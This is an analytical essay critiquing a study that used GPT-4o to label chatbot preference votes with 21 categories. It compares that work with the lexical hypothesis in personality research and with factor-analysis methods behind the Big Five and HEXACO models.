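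Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting others to apply more widely. This raised coverage, but average held-out accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, less than the uncertainty in either figure. They conclude that coverage is a weak guide to how well a list of principles predicts choices, even when the accuracy of each principle on its own is also known. Two principles with high coverage may be nearly identical in meaning, and a list does not include a rule for resolving conflicts between its principles.

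The wording of the instructions can change what counts as a preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked for short, general tastes, such as a liking for satirical humor, and gave "It has better acting" as an example of what to avoid, because it is a judgment of quality and not a preference. Clarity and accuracy, two of the three most common categories in the list of 21, would probably not qualify by that standard, since hardly anyone wants an answer to be less clear or less accurate. Their high counts may mostly show that the losing answers were bad. Movva and colleagues avoid the choice of wording at the start by learning features from the data instead of proposing them in advance.

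### The survey of raters

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's reasons with 50 people recruited online, who did 20 tasks each. In each task, a rater read a question and two answers and was told that most people preferred the first answer, although the dataset records only the vote of the one visitor who asked the question. The rater then ticked every reason they thought applied from a list of five detailed reasons and "other reason(s)". One of the five was GPT-4o's own reason for that comparison. The researchers drew the other four at random from the same category and topic, the same topic, the same category, and the whole dataset.

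Raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, far more often than the reason from the whole dataset. Three language models given the same test ticked it more than 90% of the time. Raters also ticked reasons from the same category more often than random ones, which suggests that the categories group similar reasons. These results are decent evidence that GPT-4o's explanations make sense to people.

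The test was easy, though. In the published example, a user asked for three concise statements that are true of both cars and computers. Two of the options were about being brief and to the point. The others were a peaceful tone, a concise explanation of a sonnet's theme, and customization for a specific project. A rater could rule out most of these without knowing why the user had voted as they did. A harder test would offer several plausible reasons for the same choice, such as brevity, accuracy and layout.

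Raters ticked "other reason(s)" in 8.35% of cases, but this doesn't establish Vodrahalli and colleagues' conclusion that the 21 categories cover over 90% of all real human preferences. The raters never saw the 21 categories as a set, and they were guessing at someone else's motives. They could tick a plausible reason even if a more important one was missing from the list. The options were also built from a category already assigned to the comparison, so comparisons that fit none of the categories apparently had no chance of being included. Researchers could test coverage directly by having people make their own choices, showing them all 21 categories, and counting how often they answer "none of these".

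In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), voters submitted a data-analysis task, compared reports by two AI agents, and could tick reasons for their own votes. Of the 1,751 votes with reasons, 61% cited "more complete", 48% "more accurate", 32% "better charts" and 11% "faster". Completeness resembles thoroughness, so these reasons partly agree with GPT-4o's labels. Accuracy was much more common than in the Chatbot Arena study, where it was 29%. The difference might come from the kind of task, from instructing GPT-4o to look for stylistic reasons, or from a real gap between people's reasons and a model's guesses.

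The reasons people give for their own choices have problems too. Users of *DSArena* had only seven tags, one of them "Other", so the tags cover every recorded reason by design. People may also misjudge what influenced them. Sun and colleagues found 37 comparisons in which three language models all rated one report as more correct and the other as having better figures. Users chose the more correct report in only 40% of them, while the language models chose it in 68% to 78%. The sample is small and relies on the models to judge correctness, but it suggests that accuracy may influence votes less than its 48% implies, and that a language model explaining a human choice could overrate the considerations that would have influenced its own.

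### What the categories are useful for

The categories are still useful despite the problems with the 89% figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues used them to rank chatbots separately on each quality, by calculating Elo ratings (a method from chess) from only the comparisons with a given label. These rankings show differences that an overall ranking hides. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much smaller Alpaca 13B. PaLM 2 came sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. The table also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, a year or more after the voting ended, so these are presumably older Claude models under the wrong names.

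Sun and colleagues later did the same with the reasons voters gave. Claude Opus 5 led their overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes that cited accuracy. Rankings like these are useful even if the categories overlap or leave something out, so their usefulness doesn't depend on the 89% figure.

Preferences also vary by subject. Humor and engagement were almost never reasons for a preference in conversations about computer science, but they were more common in the arts and humanities, as was innovation. The researchers suggest that even fewer categories may be enough within a single topic, which is plausible. But this variation also means that the pooled percentages depend on what people asked about. Engineering and technology alone made up 27% of the conversations in the topic table.

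The most direct test of the categories was to train models on them. For each of the 21, Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, to favour the winning answers in half of the comparisons with that label. A language model then scored their responses to the prompts in the other half on how well they showed the intended quality. Training on the conciseness comparisons made responses about 60% shorter. Engagement and humor also increased in both models.

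Vodrahalli and colleagues report a significant improvement for nearly 40% of preferences. Their results table lists 17 significant changes among the 42 combinations of model and category, which is 40%, but only 14 of these are improvements. In the other three, Qwen2 became worse at following instructions, and Ministral became worse at giving direction and at clarity. Accuracy did not change significantly in either model. The researchers point out that their training method suits style better than facts, that some categories had few examples, and that they did not adjust the settings for each category.

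These results are the best evidence that some of the labels describe real properties of the responses. If GPT-4o had assigned "concise" at random, training on those comparisons would not have cut the length by more than half. But training succeeded mostly on stylistic qualities, several of them uncommon. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy make up about 60% of the category assignments, and neither model improved significantly on any of them.

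## The lexical hypothesis: counting trait words to map personality

The *lexical hypothesis* holds that personality differences important to a community become words in its language, and that the most important become single words. In 1884 Francis Galton sampled pages from the index of a dictionary and estimated that English had at least 1,000 words for character, each with its own shade of meaning but overlapping with others. Later researchers collected such words in full because they expected the vocabulary to show which differences between people matter, and the Big Five came out of word lists compiled on this basis.

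### From words to differences

People need to predict how others will behave, so they talk about the differences that affect them, and frequent talk keeps a word in use. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, add that more important differences should have a denser vocabulary. A language should have many near-synonyms for them that people use often, and most languages should have a word for each. If this is true, a dictionary contains the differences that matter, and a representative set of its words describes a representative set of those differences.

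The lexical hypothesis appeals to psychologists because they could invent questionnaire items without limit, such as "likes parties" or "enjoys large weddings", so nobody can show that a questionnaire covers personality fairly. A dictionary has a finite number of words, so researchers can at least check which ones a selection has left out.

In *The Description of Personality* (1943), Raymond Cattell, who built one of the first personality tests from trait words, assumed only that language has recorded every aspect of personality that has been important, interesting or useful to people. He thought the boundaries between words probably matched real units of behaviour too, but did not rely on this. He also considered the number of synonyms for a trait irrelevant. When his team sorted trait words by meaning, they grouped 48 with "talkative", 24 with "frank" and only 6 with "clever". Cattell pointed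 out that English speakers keep inventing slang for being drunk or short of money, which suggested to him that words multiply for reasons other than need.

Saucier and Goldberg would count those 48 words as evidence that talkativeness is important. The disagreement affects the results of a factor study. Suppose people rate their acquaintances on all 78 words, each word's ratings have a variance of 1, words in the same group correlate perfectly, and words in different groups don't correlate at all. The principal components then have eigenvalues of 48, 24 and 6, so talkativeness explains 62% of the variance and cleverness 8%. If the researcher keeps one word per group, each trait explains 33%. People differ in the same three independent ways in both cases, but the number of synonyms changes how much of the variance each trait explains.

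### From 18,000 words to a few hundred

In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert published a list of 17,953 terms for personality and behaviour, taken from an unabridged Webster's dictionary of about 400,000 words. They sorted the terms into four columns: 4,504 for stable traits such as "aggressive", 4,541 for temporary states such as "frantic", 5,226 for social judgments such as "worthy", and 3,682 that fitted none of these. Three other editors who sorted terms agreed with one another only about 47% of the time, so Allport and Odbert printed Odbert's own classification and called it somewhat arbitrary.

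Cattell started from the column of stable traits. He added a few hundred words, mostly from the temporary states, and dropped several hundred that he considered too vague, figurative or rare ("macaronic", "steepish"). A psychologist and a student of literature then grouped the words independently. After two or three months both were approaching about 200 categories, but some categories had no clear boundary between them, so the two had to divide the words by what Cattell called "arbitrary incisions". They settled their disagreements in discussion with other psychologists and paired most categories with their opposites.

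That left about 160 categories averaging 13.4 near-synonyms each, or roughly 2,100 words in total. About half of the original four or five thousand words had therefore dropped out, mainly rare words and forms with prefixes such as "un-" and "over-". Adding abilities and interests brought the list to 171 variables.

Cattell based the next reduction on ratings of 100 adults, each rated by an acquaintance as above or below average on all 171 variables. This gave 14,535 correlations to calculate. He grouped variables into a cluster if every pair in it correlated at 0.45 or more, a level he chose because it would keep about a tenth of the correlations. This produced about 60 clusters, and a different level would have produced a different number. The clusters and their offshoots included 135 of the 171 variables, a label coverage of 79%. In *Critique of the five-factor model of personality*, Boyle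 puts the number of clusters in Cattell's reduction at 35 or more. This is closer to the 30 to 40 variables Cattell wanted for his later factor analysis than to the 60 clusters in the 1943 paper.

In the 1960s, Warren Norman set out to expand Allport and Odbert's list of trait words. PIE Lab's *Documentation of Trait Descriptive Adjective and Type Nouns (TDATN)* reproduces his account of the procedure. His staff searched a 1961 edition of Webster's for terms missing from the list, including variant forms of the same word, and estimated the combined pool at nearly 40,000 terms. They removed words that were rare, too broad, physical or medical, or purely evaluative. One person could propose a removal, but two of the other three had to confirm it. Saucier and Goldberg report that Norman extracted 18,125 terms, so the larger figure probably includes variants that he never classified.

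Norman kept 2,797 terms for stable traits. Allport and Odbert's 1936 list already contained 2,624 of them and only 173 were new, which suggests that the 1936 search had missed few terms that met his criteria. PIE Lab recounted Allport and Odbert's list and found 17,950 terms, three fewer than the sum of the published columns. Norman gave the list's total as 17,954.

Lewis Goldberg reduced Norman's list to 1,710 words by removing the least familiar ones and those that seemed least like lasting dispositions. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms*, which puts the total at 1,711, reports that ten student judges picked the familiar words. Goldberg and others then worked with shorter selections, some of which are in the table.

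| Word list | Terms kept | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Allport and Odbert, 1936 | 17,953 | Keep dictionary terms for personality or behaviour |
| Their column of stable traits | 4,504 | Set aside states, social judgments and miscellaneous terms |
| Cattell, 1943 | 171 | Merge synonyms and most opposites, then add abilities and interests |
| Norman, 1967 | 2,797 | Drop rare, broad, physical and purely evaluative terms; keep stable traits |
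| Goldberg, 1976 and 1982 | 1,710 | Drop the least familiar and least trait-like terms |
| Goldberg, 1990 | 339 | Use self-ratings to refine 100 clusters of near-synonyms |
| Saucier and Goldberg, 1996 | 435 | Keep the most familiar adjectives |

Goldberg's 339 adjectives are less than 2% of the 1936 list. Each cut was reasonable, since nobody can rate a friend on 18,000 words and some of them, such as "cunctatious", are obscure. But the cuts weren't random, and some removed whole kinds of difference between people. Saucier and Goldberg report that studies that keep strongly evaluative words can find an extra factor for them, and perhaps another for attractiveness if they keep words about looks. The claim that a word list represents personality therefore depends on what researchers first decide to count as personality.

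Researchers can now use language models to repeat the search instead of relying on a few readers. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* (2025) trained models to recognize trait words, applied them to the vocabulary of Google Books, and checked the results with a GPT model. The final list had 2,847 words, within 2% of Norman's total. The match is partly luck, because the models gave each word a probability of being a trait word, and a stricter threshold would have left fewer words.

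### Do important traits have more words?

The most direct test of the hypothesis in English is Dustin Wood's *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (2015). Wood had Americans rate the importance of 498 common adjectives for describing people. If the hypothesis is right, more important words should have more synonyms, people should use them more often, and ratings of them should correlate more strongly with ratings of other trait words. *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages* (Joshua Wood, Gurven and Goldberg, 2020) reports that the results supported the prediction about correlations but not those about synonyms and frequency. It also reports that important words were more likely to load highly on principal components.

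The history of English makes the failure on synonyms less surprising. Joshua Wood and colleagues attribute the language's unusually large number of synonyms partly to the Norman invasion in the eleventh century, after which English absorbed words from other language families. Some traits may have several names because English borrowed words for them from several languages.

The successful prediction concerns ratings of people, so it does little to support measuring importance by counting dictionary entries. General liking may also partly explain it. Someone who likes a colleague will tend to call that colleague kind, honest and fair, which are all important words. Saucier and Goldberg note that when researchers extract only one factor from trait ratings, it contrasts desirable qualities with undesirable ones. Still, the result matters for factor studies, because words that correlate with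 many others have more influence on the principal components. The components may therefore be a fair guide to what raters care about, even though the number of synonyms is not.

The evidence on frequency is mixed. In *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*, Leising, Scharloth and colleagues (2014) collected 624 adjectives from German participants' descriptions of people they knew. Raters judged each word's importance, its social desirability and how easily the quality can be observed. Participants had used the more important words more often. Their descriptions of real acquaintances are closer to the kind of talk the hypothesis is about. Dustin Wood used only common adjectives, which narrows the range of frequencies and makes a relationship harder to detect. The results could also differ because one study used German words and the other English.

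Neither study could test the most basic premise, that important differences get named, because both began with words and would have missed any difference without a name. A test would have to start with differences identified in some other way and then look for names for them. Cattell did something like this when he took more than twenty sets of types and syndromes from psychology, including introversion and the classical temperaments, and looked for their components among his categories of ordinary words. He was astonished to need almost no new categories. The main exceptions were some neurotic and psychotic traits. But the test was lenient, because Cattell had first split each syndrome into component traits, which psychologists had often described in ordinary language.

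Other researchers have looked for concepts that many languages share. In a 2014 study, Saucier and two colleagues examined dictionaries of 12 languages from societies that had been relatively isolated from one another, including Maasai, Inuktitut and Fijian. They found 28 English words that appeared in the translations for all 12. Joshua Wood and colleagues count about ten of these as describing personality or emotional states that can characterize a person, such as "stupid" and "jealous". Most of the others are words like "big", "old" and "blind".

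Counting exact words can miss shared concepts. If one dictionary translates a word as "intelligent" and another uses "smart", neither English word appears in both. Joshua Wood and colleagues therefore matched dictionary entries to Goldberg's 100 clusters of near-synonyms and added a 13th language, Tsimane, from Bolivia. Nine clusters had a match in all 13 languages, and six more had a match in 12.

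Nine may be too low, because the dictionaries varied in size. The Khoekhoe dictionary, with 2,592 entries for human attributes, had matches for 90 of the clusters, while the Tsimane dictionary, with 365, had matches for 34. In the 2014 project, "hunger", "thirst", "pain" and "pleasure" were each missing from one of the 12 dictionaries, though it's hard to believe that any language can't express them. Even a perfect count would show only that a concept is widespread. Using that alone as evidence that the concept is important would assume the premise being tested.

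### What a vocabulary leaves out

In 1995, Jack Block objected that the five-factor approach builds a science on the vocabulary of laypeople, who are novices at describing personality. Some psychologically important traits may also be too complex for a single word. Drew Westen, a clinical psychologist, argued that laypeople use trait words ambiguously, so models built from those words capture ordinary impressions of people but not what an expert would notice. Dan McAdams called the five-factor model a "psychology of the stranger" because it provides the kind of information people want about someone they have just met.

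Cattell had already conceded part of this. He expected few words for behaviour that affects only the physical world, and joked that if chairs and cheeses could talk, we would have trait words for light and heavy sitters and for the behaviour of digestive organs. The same reasoning applies to private habits of thought, because people have little reason to name a difference in others that they can't notice or that doesn't affect them.

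In a chapter of *The Five-Factor Model of Personality* (1996), Saucier and Goldberg replied to Block that common speech may be a poor guide to psychological subtleties but is a powerful guide to what people find salient. Their 2001 article compares trait words to everyday concepts such as height, weight and age, which a science of physical differences needs but must also go beyond. They also argue that physicists can ignore ordinary language but personality researchers cannot, because people, unlike atoms and stars, talk about one another, and much of personality consists of behaviour that has meaning for others.

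Saucier and Goldberg restrict their claim to observable characteristics and say that words provide a framework for describing personality, not necessarily for explaining it. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, who helped develop a six-factor model from lexical studies, likewise defend the approach as a way to find the main dimensions of personality rather than their causes. So the defenders accept that the vocabulary has gaps. Their reply is a good reason to start with trait words, but Block's objection still applies to anyone who treats the dimensions found in them as a complete account of personality.

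Another objection is that most lexical studies use only adjectives. Of 2,836 Swahili words relevant to personality, about 7% are adjectives, 53% are nouns and 40% are verbs. English speakers also describe people with nouns, many of them unflattering, such as "jerk" and "cynic". *High dimensionality structure in English language personality type nouns* found that a solution with 13 factors was the most robust of the informative ones, and that nearly half of those factors had no large correlation with any of the Big Five. Saucier and Goldberg accept that studies shouldn't be limited to adjectives. They give the example of "He is drunk", "He is a drunk" and "He's been drinking", which describe related things with an adjective, a noun and a verb.

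Trait adjectives are also abstract. The forum post *Which personality traits are real?* argues that rating people on words such as "outgoing" and "kind" involves so much abstraction that it is unclear how real the resulting traits are. Saucier and Goldberg argue, however, that "sociable" is simply broader than "likes parties", and that large sets of questionnaire scales yield much the same factors as single words. That agreement is weaker support than it sounds because, as they also mention, a highly influential questionnaire was modeled on the Big Five. Cutler and Condon's *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* argues that studies linking personality to life outcomes almost never compare rival models, which makes it harder for a better one to displace the Big Five.

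### What a count of words can show

A count of trait words is reasonable evidence of what a community finds worth discussing, provided that it measures actual use and doesn't rely on synonyms alone, but it is poor evidence of how many independent ways people differ. A single word can cover two differences. Cattell's list has separate entries for "sociable" meaning enjoying meeting people and meaning liking company, and for being kind by disposition and kind on principle. Many words can also describe one difference, and Cattell thought that 20 or so narrow clusters might reduce to two or three factors. Only ratings of people can distinguish these cases, by showing whether those who have one quality also tend to have the other.

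The 2025 study of English trait words includes a coverage claim much like the one about 21 categories of preference. It proposes four factors (fitness, agency, communion and traditionalism) and reports that they cover 96% of trait words, compared with 79% for the Big Five. Four factors can cover more words than five if they are broader. Fitness, for example, includes attractiveness, which earlier lists mostly left out.

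The four factors also come from ratings of words. Over 3,000 English speakers helped rate the words on 24 dimensions, such as friendliness and morality, that the researchers had selected from earlier work. The factors therefore describe how the words' meanings overlap. If everyone were equally honest, honesty would not vary between people, but the word "honest" would keep its meaning and its place in this analysis.

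The study also found that words for communion (warmth and morality) are more often negative than positive, while words for agency (assertiveness and competence) are more often positive. The researchers suggest that cooperation is common, so it's more useful to warn others about someone who doesn't cooperate, while skill is rare enough that people mention it when they see it. If they are right, the number of words for a quality depends on how useful it is to report, which is different from how much people vary in it.

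### Value words and labels written by a language model

Psychologists have also applied the lexical method to values, collecting a language's words for values and looking for structure among them. Theories such as Shalom Schwartz's account of basic human values instead begin with a set of proposed motives. Values are closer to preferences than traits are, because they concern what people want. But someone who values honesty and freedom might want either a long or a short answer to a question about a broken dishwasher, so a map of values would still leave out much of what matters when people compare chatbots.

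The argument for trusting a dictionary mostly does not apply to the 4,469 labels that GPT-4o wrote for Vodrahalli and colleagues, even though the list looks like a dictionary of preferences and merging its labels resembles Cattell's sorting of synonyms. A word stays in a language only if many speakers keep finding it useful, but a label entered the list if GPT-4o generated it once. GPT-4o learned from human writing, so common labels such as "clarity" do reflect distinctions that people make, but how often it applied them to the votes depended on one model and one prompt.

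The usual signs of importance are also unreliable here. GPT-4o wrote short labels because it was instructed to, so a short label doesn't indicate that anyone needed a short word. The number of near-synonyms is a poor guide to importance, as it was in Dustin Wood's study, and the counts for relevance and conciseness showed this.

Finding a preference in the output of many models would be the closest equivalent to finding a concept in many languages. The lists of principles that Clifford and colleagues got from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini had little in common. A match would have been weaker evidence than one between Inuktitut and Fijian, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

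GPT-4o's labels share one limitation with trait words. A community has few words for what it cannot observe, and GPT-4o could not observe the circumstances of the person voting. It could not have known, for example, that someone preferred the shorter answer because they were reading it on a phone. Saucier and Goldberg's best argument for studying trait words is that people use them to deal with one another. That argument does not apply to labels from a model that took no part in the conversation.

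A study closer to the lexical approach would collect the words users choose to praise or criticize answers, preferably in several unrelated languages, and count how many people independently use each word. That would give better evidence of what users care about. To learn how many separate tastes they have, a researcher would also need repeated choices from the same users.

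## Variance explained and the dispute over the number of personality factors

Psychologists cut the dictionary down to a few hundred trait words, asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on those words, and looked for a smaller number of dimensions behind the ratings. They have disagreed about that number since the 1940s. Proposals range from two to more than thirty, and researchers have sometimes reached different numbers using the same words and raters. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that statistical methods don't settle, mainly which words to include and how many dimensions to keep.

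### Principal components and factors

The analysis starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each person and a column for each word. Researchers usually rescale each column to have a variance of 1, so that words with more widely spread ratings don't count for more. With p words, the total variance is then p. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of words and arrange the results in a square table, the *correlation matrix*, with 1s on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances of the principal components. They add up to p, so a component with an eigenvalue of λ explains λ/p of the total variance.

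A word's *loading* on a component is its correlation with that component, and the squared loading is the share of the word's variance that the component explains. The squared loadings of all the words on one component add up to that component's eigenvalue. A word's squared loadings on all the components a researcher keeps add up to its *communality*, the share of its variance that those components explain together. If a researcher keeps two components and a word has loadings of 0.7 and 0.4 on them, its communality is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65.

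The arithmetic is simplest when every pair of words has the same positive correlation, r. The first component is then just the average of all the words, and its share of the total variance is

share of the first component = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

For five words with r = 0.56, the first component explains 3.24/5, or about 65%, of the variance. Each of the other four components has an eigenvalue of 1 − r, or 0.44, and explains about 9%. With 50 words and the same correlation, the first component would explain only 57%. Even if the five words were unrelated, each component would explain 20%. Percentages from short and long questionnaires are therefore not directly comparable.

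Principal components describe all of the variance in the ratings, including the quirks of single words and careless answers. *Factor analysis* tries to separate these from what the words have in common. A *factor* is an unobserved variable assumed to produce the correlations among several measurements. With one factor, the model is

rating = (loading × factor) + unique part

The unique part contains the meaning specific to that word and random error, and it is unrelated to the unique part of every other word. The correlation between two words is then the product of their loadings. Researchers often replace the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of the communalities, so that they analyze only shared variance.

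In the five-word example, a single factor with loadings of √0.56, or about 0.75, reproduces every correlation exactly. It accounts for 56% of the total variance and 100% of the *common variance*, the part that the words share. The variance explained for the same ratings can therefore be 65%, 56% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the denominator is total or common variance. Psychologists often call principal components "factors" too, and several of the best-known studies of trait words used them.

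### The choice of words and of people

Synonyms raise a trait's share of the variance, as they did for talkativeness among Cattell's words, and they can keep other traits from appearing as factors. Suppose people differ on ten unrelated traits and a questionnaire has one word for each. Every eigenvalue is 1, so each trait explains 10% of the variance. If the questionnaire adds ten exact synonyms for one trait, 11 of its 20 words measure that trait. The trait's eigenvalue rises to 11 and it explains 55% of the variance, while the other nine traits fall to 5% each. Factor analysis makes the imbalance worse, because a word that is the only measure of its trait shares no variance with the other words. The trait with 11 words would account for all of the common variance, and the other nine would not appear as factors.

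The same thing would happen in a study of chatbot answers that measured length in ten ways and accuracy in one.

Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, assume that the selection of variables is by far the most important influence on the factors, and the history they tell supports this. Cattell added technical terms to the trait words, many of them for mental disorders, so emotional stability was over-represented. He also replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test. Later researchers dropped the test, so nothing in their data measured intelligence directly, and they named their fifth factor "Culture". When Peabody and Goldberg put ratings of intelligence back, "Intellect" was a better name for that factor. In 1963 Norman chose 20 of Cattell's 35 scales, the four clearest examples of each of five factors. Many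 later studies used those 20 scales, which made them likely to find the same five factors.

The percentages also depend on whom people rate. Peabody and Goldberg used the same 57 scales, such as bold–timid and warm–cold, but varied the person being rated. One group of 157 students rated themselves. Another group of 126 rated themselves, an acquaintance they liked and one they did not.

| Person described | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | All five factors |
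|---|---|---|---|
| Self (157 students) | 11% | 6% | 42% |
| Self (126 students) | 9% | 8% | 40% |
| Liked acquaintance | 13% | 6% | 49% |
| Acquaintance not liked | 11% | 5% | 48% |
| Both acquaintances, pooled | 23% | 4% | 58% |

Agreeableness explains about twice as much variance in the pooled ratings of liked and disliked people as in either set alone. Students described the people they liked as much warmer and kinder, and pooling adds this difference to the variance. Emotional stability explains less variance in the pooled ratings, because some words that had correlated with it now vary mainly with whether the student liked the person.

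### Where to stop counting

There are as many principal components as words (or one fewer than the number of people, if that is smaller), so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. A common one is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single word does. The trouble is that unrelated words always correlate slightly by chance. In a large table of random answers from n people to p items, the largest eigenvalue is close to

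(1 + √(p/n))²

*A Hierarchical Analysis of 1,710 English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* (Ashton, Lee and Goldberg, 2004) used ratings from 310 people. If those people had answered at random, the largest eigenvalue would have been about 11, and all 309 components with any variance would have had eigenvalues above 1. The rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 would therefore have kept 309 factors.

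*Parallel analysis* corrects for this. The researcher generates random data of the same size and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones. However, the method tests only whether a component is larger than chance would produce. As more people take part, the random eigenvalues fall towards 1, so smaller components pass.

In Cattell's *scree test*, the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and judges by eye where the curve flattens out (scree is the rubble at the foot of a cliff). *Big Two Supplemental Tables* lists the first ten eigenvalues for Polish self-ratings on 287 trait words. Rounded, they are 9.4 and 8.0 for the first two components, 4.5 and 4.2 for the next two, 3.2 and 2.6 for the fifth and sixth, and between 1.7 and 1.9 for the last four. The steepest drop comes after the second component, a smaller one comes after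 the fourth, and the curve is nearly flat from the seventh onwards. One could defend keeping two, four or six components, although all ten pass the eigenvalue-above-1 rule.

The rules disagree because one requires a component to explain more variance than a single word, another more than chance would produce, and a third visibly more than the next component. In *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* (2022), Gerard Saucier objects that both the scree test and parallel analysis use only the size of components before rotation, whereas researchers interpret them after rotation. If a solution with more factors is interpretable and recurs when the method changes, Saucier sees no reason to discard it. He suggests a better upper limit may be the number of factors that explain 50–60% of the variance.

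The choice of questions can also produce a sharp bend in the curve. In *Study Report*, Over gave 149 questions to 343 people in the United States and found that the fifth factor added over 5% to the variance explained, while the sixth added less than half as much. The seventh and eighth added nearly as much as the sixth. Over takes this as support for five factors. But 102 of the 149 questions came from an existing test of the Big Five, so the questionnaire contained a full set of items for each of those five traits. The study also included questions about a sixth trait, which makes the result more informative, but it can't show that a new sample of questions would give the same bend.

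### Rotation

After deciding how many components to keep, researchers usually rotate them to make them easier to name. Suppose "kind" has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 on two components, and "bold" has loadings of 0.6 and −0.6. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each word load on only one component, with loadings of 0.85 and 0 for "kind" and 0 and 0.85 for "bold". Both words still have a communality of 0.72, and the two components together explain the same variance as before.

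*Varimax*, the most common rotation method, keeps the axes at right angles and makes the squared loadings on each axis as unequal as possible. *Oblique* methods such as oblimin let the factors correlate with one another. Goldberg showed in 1990 that the choice of rotation makes little difference to a five-factor solution in English, but Saucier reports that it matters for solutions with more factors. Varimax tends to leave a few large factors intact, and getting more than about a dozen meaningful factors from it is hard.

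Rotation also changes how the variance is divided. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon reanalysed ratings on 435 common adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had published in 1996. Before rotation, the first component contributed 32% of the variance that the five explained together, and the fifth contributed 10%. After varimax rotation, these shares were 27% and 12%, so the five factors look more equal in importance than the unrotated components. The first two or three components hardly changed as Cutler and Condon extracted more, one at a time, so the evidence for the first three is stronger than for the fourth and fifth.

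Researchers can rotate the same components in more than one sensible way. Peabody and Goldberg rotated their three largest factors, which resembled extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, into a dimension of general evaluation (good or bad) and two descriptive ones, tight–loose and assertive–unassertive. Both versions explain the same amount of variance, so variance explained cannot show which describes personality better.

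### Five factors and what they leave out

In 1934 Louis Thurstone analysed ratings on 60 adjectives and was surprised that so few factors could account for them. Goldberg quotes him in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* as writing that the description of personality "may not be quite so hopelessly complex" as people sometimes thought. Cattell later saw at least 12 factors in ratings on his 35 scales. When Donald Fiske in 1949, and Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal in 1961, analysed the same kind of ratings by more common methods, only five factors were replicable.

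Goldberg's 1990 study gave the Big Five a broader basis. In one part, 187 students rated themselves on 1,431 adjectives, which Goldberg grouped into 75 clusters. The five factors were extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and intellect (also called openness). *What Is Beyond the Big Five?* (Saucier and Goldberg, 1998) reports that Goldberg also looked for further factors and found small ones for thrift, sensuality and religiosity, but none of them recurred in his other analyses. Most consisted of only one or two clusters. By the logic of the synonym example, a trait with so few items has little chance of forming a factor, even if people differ on it.

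The five factors leave most of the variance in single adjectives unexplained. Cutler and Condon reproduced the analysis of the 435-adjective study, which combined 507 self-ratings with 392 ratings of acquaintances, and report that the five components explain 22.4% of the variance. Saucier puts the usual figure in lexical studies at about a quarter.

The 40–58% in Peabody and Goldberg's study is consistent with that. They used 57 scales, each defined by two opposite words. Five components would explain about 9% of the variance in 57 unrelated scales, compared with about 1% in 435 unrelated adjectives. Naming both ends of a scale also probably makes it clearer to raters than a single adjective, which would reduce random error.

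Some of the unexplained variance is error, and some reflects the exact meaning of individual words. But Saucier objects to treating all of it as one or the other: "Personality data are not 75% noise!" Saucier and Goldberg's 1998 study supports him. They assembled 53 clusters of adjectives that might lie outside the Big Five and had 694 adults rate themselves on them. They counted a cluster as outside the Big Five only if its words gave consistent results and the five factors together predicted it poorly. The clearest cases were height, girth, religiousness, employment status, youthfulness and a cluster of extreme insults. Humor, frugality, cunning and prejudice were weaker candidates. Their correlations with the best combination of the five factors ranged from 0.30 to 0.45, so the factors explained at most about 20% of the variance in each.

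Whether the Big Five are complete depends partly on what one counts as a personality trait, and researchers cannot settle that by analyzing ratings. Hardly anyone would call height a personality trait, so it is reasonable to leave it out of a model of personality, but religiousness and humor are harder to exclude.

### A sixth factor

In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared studies of trait words in seven languages (Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish) and found similar six-factor solutions in all seven. The new factor, honesty-humility, contrasts sincere, fair and modest people with greedy and manipulative ones. Ashton and Lee's model, known as HEXACO, also rearranges some of the other factors. Irritability, for example, counts as low agreeableness in HEXACO but as part of neuroticism in many Big Five questionnaires.

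The replication across languages is good evidence that honesty-humility is not specific to one language. The English evidence is less clear-cut. When Ashton, Lee and Goldberg analysed the 1,710 adjectives, the five-factor solution resembled the Big Five, but its agreeableness and emotional stability factors were rotated closer to the versions found in other languages. Psychologists working in English and Korean could therefore agree on most of the content and still divide it into factors differently.

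Which six factors emerge also depends on the words studied. Ashton and Lee's comparison used studies that concentrated on stable dispositions. Saucier's *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (2009) used wider selections of words about people and found a different set of six. The number of factors can therefore replicate even when their content does not, so agreement on "six" is weaker evidence than it seems.

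### Three factors across languages

To compare factors from different studies, psychologists calculate a *congruence coefficient* from the two factors' loadings on the same words. It equals 1 if the two lists of loadings are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Cutler and Condon follow a convention that two factors are the same if the coefficient is above 0.95 and fairly similar if it is from 0.85 to 0.94.

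In *Only Three Factors of Personality Description Are Fully Replicable Across Languages*, De Raad, Di Blas and colleagues (2010) applied this measure to 14 studies of trait words. They extracted solutions with one to six factors from each study and compared all 91 pairs of studies, using the words each pair had in common. Before each comparison they rotated one solution to match the other as closely as possible, which should favour replication. Even so, on average only the solutions with up to three factors were replicable. The three factors resemble extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

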